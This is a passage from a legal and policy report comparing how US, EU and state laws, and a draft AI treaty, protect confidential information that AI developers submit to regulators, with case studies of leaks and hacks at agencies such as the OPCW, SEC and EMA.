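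Exemption 5 might help because it covers internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as drafts and legal advice, and gives some protection to commercial information that the government generates. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute requires or allows agencies to withhold. The chemical-weapons law is one such statute, but courts hold agencies to the exact scope of these laws. In the food-stamp case, the Department of Agriculture first relied on Exemption 3. An appeals court ruled in 2014 that the statute it cited did not cover stores' food-stamp revenue.

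Exemption 1 covers properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy. An agency might classify a report on a model that can break into computer networks, and the exemption would then apply whether or not the developer had kept the report private. But classification protects the state's interests, and the state can end it when those interests change.

### Punishing officials and stopping a release

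An exemption allows an agency to refuse a request but does not by itself forbid release. That prohibition usually comes from the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal statute that bars federal officials from disclosing, without legal authority, a wide range of company information, including processes, operations, profits and losses. An official who breaks it faces up to a year in prison, a fine and dismissal. The D.C. Circuit had held that the statute covered everything in Exemption 4, so an agency had to withhold whatever the exemption allowed it to withhold. In 2019 the Supreme Court adopted a looser definition of "confidential", which may have widened the exemption beyond the statute. Another appeals court left that question open in 2022.

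Other countries set much longer prison sentences for disclosing particular kinds of information. In their survey of laws under the chemical weapons treaty, Tanzman and Kellman found a maximum of two years in the United Kingdom and ten in South Africa. A long sentence can deter only officials who think investigators might trace a leak to them, and prosecutions under the American statute are rare.

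A company cannot sue under the Trade Secrets Act. However, the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies may challenge a planned release under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on judicial review of agencies, as Department of Justice guidance explained at the time. Agencies therefore normally warn a company before they release its information. A lawsuit can prevent a planned release, but not a leak, because the company gets no warning of a leak.

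### When publication takes property

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to register pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency. A 1978 law let the agency publish safety data and use one company's data when judging a rival's application. The Court reasoned that a trade secret's value lies in the owner's ability to keep others out, which publication permanently ends. Whether the government had taken Monsanto's property depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted each batch of data.

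| When Monsanto submitted data | What federal pesticide law then provided | Outcome of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No guarantee of secrecy | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for material that the company marked as a trade secret | A taking, if the agency broke the guarantee |
| After 30 September 1978 | Advance notice that the agency could use and publish the data | No taking |

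Monsanto could not stop the agency from publishing the data from the middle period and could only claim compensation afterwards. Under the decision, a legislature can avoid paying by not promising confidentiality. In the Court's view, companies that submit data after a clear warning have accepted the terms in exchange for the right to sell.

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) limited a state's ability to justify publishing trade secrets by giving companies advance notice. If notice were always enough, a state could obtain any secret without paying for it by announcing that it intended to. A 1996 Massachusetts law required tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists if this could reduce health risks. The state argued that the companies knew the rule and could stop selling cigarettes there. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for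 most of New England, struck down the publication rules, though its judges disagreed about the reasons. The lead opinion held that permission to keep selling a lawful product was not a special benefit that the state could trade for a company's recipes. It also doubted that publishing whole recipes would do much for public health.

xAI, the company behind the Grok model, has now made the same claim in a lawsuit to block California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The law covers models released as far back as January 2022, before it existed (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). This helps xAI, since it had no warning when it built those models. But the claim also depends on whether the law requires companies to disclose anything secret, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general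 summaries without suing. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). The ruling leaves the constitutional question unsettled, and a company with specific evidence might do better.

Sokhansanj notes that laws that send information to a regulator and limit its release are less exposed to such claims than laws that order publication. Under the Monsanto decision, however, a firm guarantee of secrecy may reassure developers but also creates an expectation of confidentiality that could make a later release expensive.

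### Professional secrecy and public access in the EU

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bars EU officials, even after they leave their posts, from disclosing information covered by professional secrecy, including information about companies, their business relations and their costs. In a 2006 case about Bank Austria, the EU's lower court set three conditions for this protection: only a limited number of people know the information, its disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interest at risk deserves protection. The American test of 2019 has no harm requirement.

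The EU has no criminal code for its officials. Their institution can discipline them, but a national prosecutor may first need the institution to lift their immunity for official acts. Victims can claim damages from the EU itself. In 1985 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ordered the European Commission to pay half the losses of Stanley Adams, who had secretly reported his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, for breaking competition law. The Commission had failed to protect his identity. A company claiming damages for a leaked secret would have to prove how much money the leak had cost it.

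Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by EU institutions. Institutions must refuse access if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an inspection, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. The exceptions for public security, defence and international relations have no such override. For some files, including those on mergers and cartels, the courts let the Commission presume that disclosure would do harm without examining each document.

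Drug companies wanted the same presumption of confidentiality for studies they file with the European Medicines Agency, but the Court of Justice ruled against them in two cases on 22 January 2020. PTC Therapeutics had objected to the release of a redacted clinical study of its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, and MSD Animal Health to the release of toxicology reports on a flea and tick tablet for dogs. The Court held that the agency could examine each document individually instead of relying on a general presumption, even where one was available. A company that opposes release must explain how disclosure would specifically and actually harm it, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not hypothetical. Advocate General Hogan, who advised the Court, had recommended the opposite result.

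The Court later applied a similar approach in a 2025 case over personal data, in which the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it concerned. The Court ruled that when a company claims its method is secret, a court or supervisory authority must see the information and weigh the interests case by case. Margoni and King (2026) discuss the case in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* and propose that regulators treat secrecy claims under the AI Act in the same way, with the burden of proof on the developer. However, a judgment about an individual's right to an explanation may not fully apply to a journalist's request for a file.

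### A request for a training-compute report

Suppose a developer files a ten-page report on a training run, and a journalist asks for a copy. The report gives the number and type of chips, the address of the data centre, the length of the run and the total computing used. One page describes how the engineers divided the work among the chips.

If an American agency holds the report, it first tells the developer about the request. The page on dividing the work might count as a trade secret even under the narrow definition, because it describes a process. The totals probably aren't trade secrets, but they are commercial information, so the agency has to find out whether the developer keeps each of them private. It would look at whether the company has ever published the figures, which employees may see them and whether staff sign secrecy agreements. The address would not be protected if the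 developer had announced the site in a press release. In 2021 a Washington court refused to protect a street address that a business had put on its own website.

The agency then checks what it told the developer about secrecy when it collected the report, and considers what harm release would cause. It blacks out the protected parts and sends the journalist the rest. Either side can go to court. Exemption 4 never requires anyone to consider how much the public needs the information.

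If the developer had filed the report with the AI Office, the journalist would apply to the European Commission, which normally has 15 working days to answer. The Commission would consult the developer, who would need a specific argument for withholding each figure. The developer might argue that the chip count and the length of the training run would reveal the size of an unreleased model. That argument would weaken after the release, particularly if outsiders had already made good estimates. The journalist could reply that the public has a strong interest in the total compute, because the AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations pose systemic risks and puts stricter duties on their developers.

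The Commission could also refuse a request by arguing that release would undermine an investigation, or ask the courts to presume that releasing AI files would cause harm, as they do for cartel files. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes a separate duty of confidentiality. If the developer had filed with a national authority, that country's access law would apply instead of the EU regulation.

A journalist who requested a developer's report from US and EU authorities would probably receive a partly redacted copy from each. To keep a figure out of the released copy, the developer mainly has to show US authorities that it kept the figure private, whereas it has to show EU authorities that publishing the figure would cause harm. A developer with tight internal security but no convincing account of the harm would therefore do much better in the United States.

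### Do companies claim too much?

A company risks much more by marking too little of a report confidential than by marking all of it. The best-known figures on how often companies claim confidentiality come from American chemical regulation. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that companies claimed some information as confidential in about 95 per cent of their notices about new chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency challenged about 14 claims a year because challenges took a lot of staff time, and companies withdrew nearly all the claims it challenged.

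Companies had filed about 32,000 of these notices since 1979, or more than 1,200 a year. Even if every challenge had concerned a different notice, only slightly more than 1 per cent of notices with confidentiality claims would have been challenged. The withdrawals suggest that many claims were weak, but they don't show that 95 per cent were. Officials presumably picked the most doubtful claims, and a notice counts towards the total even if the company hid only one customer's name. Congress tightened the law in 2016. Companies now have to justify most claims when they make them, the agency must review a share of them, and most protection lapses after ten years unless the company renews it.

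Critics of the 2019 Supreme Court decision think it made the problem worse across the government. The Counter, an American food-news outlet, complained that companies could now make information secret just by saying it was. But judges have thrown out unsworn letters from companies, and one refused to accept an agency's impression of how an industry treats its data without evidence from the owners. Another held that information does not become commercial just because it might embarrass the company, which would matter for a report on an AI accident. These checks only work if somebody sues, and a newspaper has to decide whether a few blacked-out pages are worth years in court. The 2019 decision came from a request for food-stamp data that ended in 2010.

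In Europe, Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a secrecy claim against a regulator. If they failed, the regulator would see the material in a secure setting. He distinguishes this from publication, which he accepts can do real competitive damage. The distinction is sensible, because a developer's fear of its rivals doesn't justify withholding material from an official who must keep it secret.

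The reply to the critics is that companies will supply less information if governments protect it less. According to an earlier edition of the Department of Justice's guide, Exemption 4 encourages companies to volunteer information and gives the government some assurance that compulsory reports are reliable. American courts have used the same reasoning, which was part of the 1974 test and the basis of the 1992 decision. In 2019 the Supreme Court wrote that the government had promised grocers secrecy "presumably" to induce them to take part in the food-stamp programme. The justices had no figures on how many shops would have left without that promise, and it is hard to believe that many would have given up the customers.

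The argument that companies will share less if their information may be made public is much stronger for voluntary sharing than for compulsory reports. Nuclear companies could have stopped sending their institute's safety reports to the regulator. Drug companies cannot sell a medicine in Europe without filing their studies, and they continued to apply after the 2020 rulings. However, a company that is legally required to report can still write less. In a 2022 case, a Washington court found the fear of reduced candour reasonable but wanted more specific evidence before it would rule for the agency.

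California's training-data law provides limited evidence of how AI developers behave when everything they report becomes public. Sokhansanj describes OpenAI's summary as particularly general. The law asked only for a high-level summary, which may explain the lack of detail in developers' answers as much as the prospect of publication does. A regulator that wanted chip counts or training methods would need to ask for them specifically, and would face more resistance if it planned to publish the answers.

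## Confidentiality clauses in AI laws and draft treaties

Under general law, the protection of disclosed data can depend on incidental details, such as whether an agency promised confidentiality on a form. Legislators can settle these points in advance in AI laws, and several have tried since 2023. Most of their clauses are brief. The EU AI Act covers confidentiality mainly in one article of five paragraphs, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention has a whole annex on it.

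### What the EU can demand

Most providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on each model's architecture, size, training methods, data and computing use. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request this documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. An independent scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because officials cannot judge much else without knowing what a model can do and how its developer trained it.

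The AI Office usually requests documents before it seeks access to a model. According to the European Commission, it may evaluate the model if the documents prove insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states, and may also hold an informal dialogue with the provider about its own tests and safeguards. Starting with documents helps developers because documents can reveal training details but not the weights. However, an evaluation to investigate systemic risk can begin without a document request.

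Under the EU AI Act, the Commission had to keep developers' information confidential a year before it could force them to hand any over. In the amended text on ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, Article 78, on confidentiality, applies from 2 August 2025. Articles 91 and 92, which contain the powers to compel disclosure, are not on the list of early provisions, so they apply from the general date of 2 August 2026, as do the fines for model providers.

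### The five paragraphs of Article 78

Article 78 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, applies to the Commission, national authorities, the private bodies that certify AI products and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They must also protect inspections, court proceedings, security interests and classified information, which concern the state more than the company.

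Article 78 of the EU AI Act makes an exception to its trade-secret rule, taken from the EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets. The directive protects journalists, and people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the public. An official who revealed that a developer had hidden a dangerous flaw might therefore have a defence, though it would not cover selling the developer's file to a competitor.

Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary for assessing risk and exercising their powers. They must have adequate and effective cybersecurity measures, and they must delete the data as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The duty to delete goes further than anything in the chemical weapons annex, under which a state's information can stay classified indefinitely. It is especially useful for model weights because it leaves authorities with no copy for hackers to steal.

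The Commission can probably still keep material for a long time. It has five years to fine a model provider, and each formal step in its investigation restarts the clock, up to a limit of ten years. An official could plausibly argue that the file is necessary for that whole period, or longer if the case goes to court. By then a training method from 2026 will probably have little commercial value, but a record showing how a model gained access to a water company's control system could still be sensitive.

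Article 78 does not mention public requests for documents. It requires officials to protect information "in accordance with Union or national law", which leaves the EU's access regulation in place. Article 78 gives the Commission a strong argument for refusing a request, but the data-centre rules go much further by making the figures for every individual site confidential.

The article gives its strictest protection to police, immigration and asylum authorities that develop their own high-risk AI systems. The technical documentation for these systems must stay on the authority's premises. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products, can see it or get a copy on request, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it. In some cases, an authority that received information in confidence must also consult the authority it originated from before disclosing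 it. The drafters evidently chose not to extend the on-site rule to private developers.

A company also can't use Article 78 to stop authorities from alerting each other or the public to a danger, such as an unsafe model. People must still give information that criminal law requires.

### Sending a developer's file abroad

The last paragraph of Article 78 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulatory authorities in non-EU countries. The exchange must be necessary and comply with international and trade agreements. The sender and the country must also have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees an adequate level of confidentiality.

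If South Korea's science ministry, which enforces that country's AI law, asked the Commission for a test report on an American model, the Commission would have to check that a suitable arrangement with South Korea existed and that the ministry needed the report. If both conditions were met, it could send the report without the developer's consent, and the article does not require it to tell the developer.

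The article does not define "adequate". EU data-protection law uses the same word for transfers of personal data abroad, but requires the Commission to follow a formal procedure and publish its decision. The protection of a developer's secrets will depend largely on the text of each arrangement, including whether the foreign regulator may pass the file to the police or another ministry.

The wording may also exclude the most likely partners. The American and British AI institutes test models but do not regulate them, so it is doubtful whether either is a "regulatory authority". The list does not include international bodies. A treaty organisation would probably need a new legal basis to obtain EU files, but the treaty itself could provide one. Developers can avoid the problem by sending their own reports to several governments, or by agreeing to the transfer.

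### The procedural rules of July 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and fine proceedings work. Officials may request the same access as the provider's own employees, and may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it. The provider must ensure that technical or other restrictions don't materially impede the evaluation. These rules don't give an AI developer the equivalent of a chemical plant's right to cover a control panel and offer inspectors another way to check compliance, but the developer can argue that a request goes beyond what the evaluation needs.

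The Commission may also make the provider switch off any logging that could record what the officials do, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is justified, because a developer who could read the test questions would learn what the Commission suspected and could train the model to pass. But companies also use logs to notice when somebody is copying their weights. The international inspectorate for chemical weapons handles this better, since it keeps its own record of who opened each confidential file. The EU regulation does not require the Commission to keep such a record, which leaves a developer with little evidence if something later goes missing.

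Before the Commission appoints outside experts to do the testing, it must assess whether they have security procedures or access to them. It must also review their contracts with that or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must keep information secret and delete it under the same rules as officials, and the Commission can dismiss an expert whose safeguards lapse. A provider may submit reasoned concerns that an expert lacks the required independence or expertise, but it cannot veto the appointment. Member states of the chemical weapons treaty can reject an inspector without giving such reasons.

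Proceedings to impose a fine can also expose secrets. A company facing a fine has a right to see the evidence against it, and some of that evidence may come from other companies. For example, a software firm might complain that a developer withheld information about its model, and attach its own product plans. The developer first receives the documents the Commission relied on, with the secrets blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can then see nearly the whole file without redactions, though not the authorities' internal documents.

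The developer must name these advisers in advance, and they may not be its employees. They may not pass on what they read or use it for anything except the case and related proceedings. An adviser who takes a job with the developer or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the file. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document if the likely harm to its owner outweighs the developer's need to see it. These precautions are sensible, but a technical expert may still remember a rival's training method when working for their next client.

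Companies have to defend their secrecy claims document by document. The Commission can set a deadline for them to justify each claim and supply a version that others may read. If they miss it, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. It can also decide to disclose a real secret because of an overriding interest. The company then has one week to object. If it does, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision and disclose the information a week after notifying the company. The company could have as little as two weeks to prepare a case and ask a court to intervene. The threat of losing protection should discourage companies from marking everything secret, a practice American chemical regulators had trouble preventing.

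This procedure covers material that the Commission obtains for fine proceedings. Evaluation results from before that stage depend mainly on Article 78.

A separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds on-site inspections. It postponed some of the AI Act's duties and left Articles 78, 91 and 92 unchanged, but gave the AI Office direct authority over many AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and over systems in the largest online platforms. For these systems, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine records, take copies and seal rooms. The inspected company can't require its documents to stay on site.

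Officials may use information collected under the EU AI Act's inspection powers only for the purposes of the Act. Article 78 has no equally direct rule for the documents and model access that the Commission demands from model providers, although the duty to delete data once it is no longer needed has a similar effect. The AI Office must also share the findings of its outside experts and auditors with the relevant national authorities. A developer's data could therefore reach officials in several countries, all of whom are bound by Article 78.

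### Full reports for officials and summaries for everyone else

The Commission receives much of its information through a voluntary Code of Practice, which the AI Office published in July 2025 to help model providers follow the Act. More than 25 companies have signed it, including Amazon, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Early application of the AI Act*. Signatories have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty.

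The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models. Each signatory writes a report on each model and a framework that explains how it manages severe risks. It gives the AI Office the full framework within five business days of confirming it. The model report is normally due by the time the model goes on the European market, and the signatory may redact it only where national security law requires, not to protect commercially sensitive information. If the public needs to know more for safety reasons, the signatory publishes a summary, from which it can remove trade secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

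The Code thus treats officials and the public differently, much as Gauci proposed for disputes over trade secrets. But the exception for national security could matter a great deal. If an American laboratory tests a model on classified nuclear questions, the developer may be unable to send Brussels the results, which could be the ones European officials most need.

Signatories also report serious incidents, and they have five days to send a first report if a serious security breach, such as the theft of model weights, can be linked to their model. Article 78 has no matching rule that requires an authority to tell a developer that its file has leaked.

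### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since the start of 2026, requires much less of developers than EU law does. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The act does not authorize the state to demand weights or source code.

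Developers may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. Keeping the full version makes it harder to hide embarrassing material by redacting it and destroying the original. But no official routinely reads the full version, so an improper redaction will be found only if someone suspects it and checks.

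The Office of Emergency Services must restrict the risk summaries to staff with a specific need to know and protect the files from unauthorised access. The summaries, the incident reports and certain reports from employees are exempt from California's public records law. This exemption is simpler and stronger than the federal Exemption 4 because the developer doesn't have to prove that it kept the information private. It also covers reports with no commercial value, including accounts of accidents that local residents might want to read. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents with the companies' names removed.

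The state can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Officials must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security, but the act does not forbid them to share the reports. It also does not limit the purposes for which the reports can be used or set a deadline for deleting files. The penalties, up to $1 million per violation, apply to developers. Any penalty for an official who leaked a report would have to come from other state laws.

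New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, let developers publish a redacted safety protocol but allowed the attorney general and the state's homeland security division to request a fuller copy. In that copy, developers could redact only what federal law required. Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to rewrite much of it to resemble California's law. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. With the shorter deadline, first reports will often describe weaknesses that the company hasn't yet fixed, so the security of the state's files matters more.

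### Federal attempts to collect more

The US federal government tried to collect sensitive data on AI development through the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden issued that October. It required companies to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected and how the models performed in safety tests. These rules covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping amateurs build biological weapons. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

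In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on activities they planned for the next six months and answer the department's questions within 30 days. Both the order and the rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Under the act's existing confidentiality clause, if a company asked for confidential treatment, officials could publish its information only if the president decided that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who wilfully violated that clause risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

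President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the Commerce Department never put the rule into effect. The episode still shows that the United States could collect compute data under an existing secrecy clause, without a new one from Congress. Developers had reason to be wary, though, because one person could lift the protection.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would go much further. It would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and to hand over code, training data, weights and architectural details on request. A developer that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day.

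The bill would give the government copies of model weights, the most valuable files in the industry. The Department of Energy runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has more experience than most agencies in protecting dangerous secrets. But the criminal penalties in the Trade Secrets Act date from long before anyone could carry away a company's main asset on a portable drive. Congress could improve such a bill by adding the EU's existing rules on strict necessity and deletion, or by letting officials test the weights on the developer's own machines.

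### A draft treaty that would tell Washington and Beijing everything

No AI treaty in force sends inspectors to developers, but four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted one in detail. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans, which the institute, an American non-profit, regards as a threat to human survival. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, and a Technical Body would coordinate the checks.

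The draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site. Before training starts, the developer's government would report all the training code and data to the Technical Body. Governments would also register every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would list the chips' locations, quantities, serial numbers where available and connections to each other, and update the register at least every 90 days.

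Some of the safeguards resemble those for chemical inspections. Technical Body staff would review training data under supervision, with access logs and protection against copying. They could do this at the training site, and inspectors could not remove data or storage devices. At suspected sites, inspectors would need the approval of both the inspected government and the one that requested the visit. They would give the Executive Council only information relevant to the agreement.

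Other provisions undo much of this protection. The Technical Body could request checkpoints, including that of the finished model. Checkpoints are saved copies of a model and contain its weights, so the body could obtain the same file that an inspector may not take away on a memory stick. The draft leaves the details of this monitoring to an unwritten annex, which could require the body to examine checkpoints on site.

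The weights involved could be valuable, even though models in the monitored range are smaller than today's leading ones. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in training. The draft's definition of training includes later adjustments to existing models. It bans adjustments above 10²³ operations, but those between 10²² and 10²³ would be legal and monitored. If a company adjusted its best existing model within that range, the resulting checkpoint would contain that model's full weights.

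The Technical Body would have to give the American and Chinese governments all the information it received or generated, unfiltered. Read literally, this would give the Chinese government American companies' model weights, and vice versa. It is also hard to reconcile with the instruction that inspectors pass on only relevant facts, because the information listed for the two governments includes inspection results and monitoring data.

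Scher and colleagues chose this approach because the two governments don't trust each other, or an international body, to report a violation honestly, so each wants to check the raw evidence. They accept that verification could leak sensitive information but think the danger of superintelligence justifies the risk. The agreement would also make some secrets less useful, because a rival could not lawfully use a stolen method in a large training run unless the method was on a list of approved techniques. This would offer little protection if the rival's government was preparing to leave the agreement.

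Companies outside the United States and China would be worse off. Those two governments would be entitled to a French developer's chip records, while France's European partners would see them only if somebody chose to share them. Under the chemical weapons treaty, every member can at least claim the data it needs to check on the others. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues suggest that the division policing banned research could follow a practice among intelligence services, in which a recipient may not pass information on without the permission of the service that supplied it. This would help, but the duty to tell the United States and China everything would override it.

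### Set against the chemical weapons annex

The table compares the main safeguards in the chemical weapons annex with the EU's rules, California's SB 53 and the draft agreement's first ten articles, which contain its rules on reporting and inspection.

| Safeguard in the chemical weapons annex | EU AI Act and 2026 regulations | California's SB 53 | Draft superintelligence agreement, Articles I–X |
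|---|---|---|---|
| Collect only the minimum | Yes | Partly: developers send summaries | Partly: inspectors pass on relevant facts, but developers submit all training code and data |
| Access only for staff who need it | No general rule for company files | Yes, for risk summaries | Partly: supervised and logged access to training data |
| Levels of classification | None of its own | None | None |
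| Power to reject individual inspectors | No: providers can only raise concerns about outside experts | No inspections | Yes, for governments, at suspected sites |
| Managed access on the premises | No | No inspections | Partly: on-site review, and lighter checks at sensitive sites |
| Conditions on sharing with other states | Confidentiality arrangement with an adequate level of protection | None | United States and China receive everything |
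| Procedure for investigating leaks | None specific to company secrets | None | None for company secrets |

Files may be protected even where the table has a blank. The Commission can apply its general internal rules on classified documents and staff discipline to a developer's file. But general rules leave more to the judgement of whoever receives the file. None of the three AI texts gives model weights a default level of secrecy, whereas the chemical weapons policy gives one to process diagrams.

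The three texts are weakest on remedies after a leak. The first ten articles of the draft agreement make it a violation to reveal a whistleblower's identity without authorisation and refer the matter to a dispute procedure, but they contain no equivalent for a company's secrets. Under the EU rules, a developer would have to sue for damages or persuade the Commission to investigate its own staff. It would first have to find out about the leak, and none of the three texts requires the authority to notify the developer.

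## Leaks and hacks at authorities and how firms reacted

Secrecy clauses govern how officials treat a company's file, but whether the file stays secret also depends on an agency's passwords, software and staff. Several authorities have admitted losing confidential files, so we can examine what went wrong and whether companies sent them less afterwards. The most informative case is an email breach at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an American bank regulator, which came to light in 2025. Some of the country's largest banks reportedly responded by sending the OCC less information electronically.

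The best-known cases are leaks by insiders or thefts by outsiders. Lawful disclosure and reuse of information within government rarely count as breaches, so they seldom become public in the same way.

### Leaks by staff

In March 2019 the OPCW, the international chemical weapons inspectorate, reported reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma the year before. That May an internal engineering assessment by one of its inspectors appeared online. He thought two gas cylinders at the scene had more likely been placed there by hand than dropped from an aircraft. That conclusion would have pointed away from the Syrian government. WikiLeaks later published internal emails and other papers critical of the investigation.

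The Director-General, Fernando Arias, ordered an investigation, as the Confidentiality Annex allows. In February 2020 the investigators reported that two former officials had breached their duty of confidentiality. Arias said the men were not whistle-blowers and had known only part of the evidence. Their supporters replied that the men had exposed a flawed inquiry. Both men had already left the organisation, so it could no longer dismiss them.

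No company is known to have lost anything through these leaks. They damaged the OPCW's reputation, and Russia repeatedly cited the papers in defence of Syria, but there is no sign that member states cut back their declarations about chemical plants. The motive matters most for AI. The two officials thought their organisation had got an important finding wrong, and were not selling secrets. An AI evaluator who believed that superiors had played down a dangerous test result might feel the same, and the American sanctions on companies that profit from stolen secrets would not deter such a person.

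In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator of lenders, disclosed that an employee had sent confidential records, including data on about 256,000 consumers, to a personal email account. According to SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), a letter from four financial trade groups to the US Treasury, the bureau's inspector general later found that it lacked controls on who could see confidential information about the firms it supervises, and that it had no defined process for telling those firms about a breach.

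### Thefts by outsiders

In April 2018 Dutch military intelligence caught four Russian intelligence officers next door to the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in their hire car for breaking into Wi-Fi networks and capturing passwords. The OPCW was working on the Douma attack and on the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The Netherlands expelled the men and said that October that the operation had failed. Russia denied wrongdoing. The officers were probably after those two investigations and had no obvious interest in solvent makers' production figures. The OPCW also handles confidential declarations on a network separate from its office systems, so stolen Wi-Fi passwords might not have been enough to reach them.

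Hackers broke into the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2016 to steal company information. Listed companies file their financial reports through the SEC's EDGAR system, and they can send a test filing first to check that it works. Some test filings contained real earnings figures that investors had not yet seen. The hackers exploited a software flaw to steal thousands of files, and traders used the figures to trade before 157 earnings announcements, making at least $4.1 million. In one case, according to prosecutors, the hackers copied a test filing six minutes after it arrived, and a trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares over the next 20 minutes or so. Shortly afterwards, the company announced that it expected record earnings, and the trader sold the shares for a profit of more than $270,000.

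The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but learned of the possible trading only in August 2017, and it told the public a month later. Most of the losses probably fell on the investors who had sold to the traders. Companies went on filing, as the law requires of anyone with listed shares, but the SEC delayed some of its own data collection. In December 2017 it gave large investment funds nine more months before they had to send monthly portfolio data through EDGAR, and told them to keep the records themselves in the meantime.

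The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, announced in December 2020 that hackers had broken into its systems. They took documents on COVID-19 vaccines, including files from Pfizer and BioNTech's application and from Moderna's. The companies' own systems were not involved. In January 2021 some of the documents appeared online, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of the correspondence in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines.

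Some of the leaked emails were genuine and discussed why early commercial batches of the Pfizer vaccine contained less intact RNA than the clinical trial batches. The agency had resolved this concern before recommending approval, but readers could not easily tell real concerns from invented ones. The obvious way for a company or an agency to prove that a document is fake is to publish the original, but that would disclose the information it wants to keep secret. A leaked AI evaluation would create the same problem, since somebody could edit it to make a model look either harmless or far more dangerous than it is. The vaccine makers kept supplying data, as they had no reason to stop in the middle of a pandemic with large orders waiting, and the EU authorised both vaccines within a month of the announcement.

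In January 2024 hackers got into an online portal run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps other US agencies defend their networks, through a flaw in a remote-access product made by the software company Ivanti. The portal held chemical plants' lists of dangerous substances, vulnerability assessments and security plans. The agency had encrypted the files and found no evidence that anyone had copied them, but in June it warned the plants that the hackers might have accessed their data.

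Congress had let the law behind this chemical security programme lapse in July 2023, six months before the intrusion. The agency could no longer demand the plans but still held them. A duty to delete data once it is no longer needed, like the one in Article 78 of the EU AI Act, could have reduced the amount of data at risk, although officials who expected Congress to revive the programme might have argued that they still needed the files.

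### The email breach at the bank regulator

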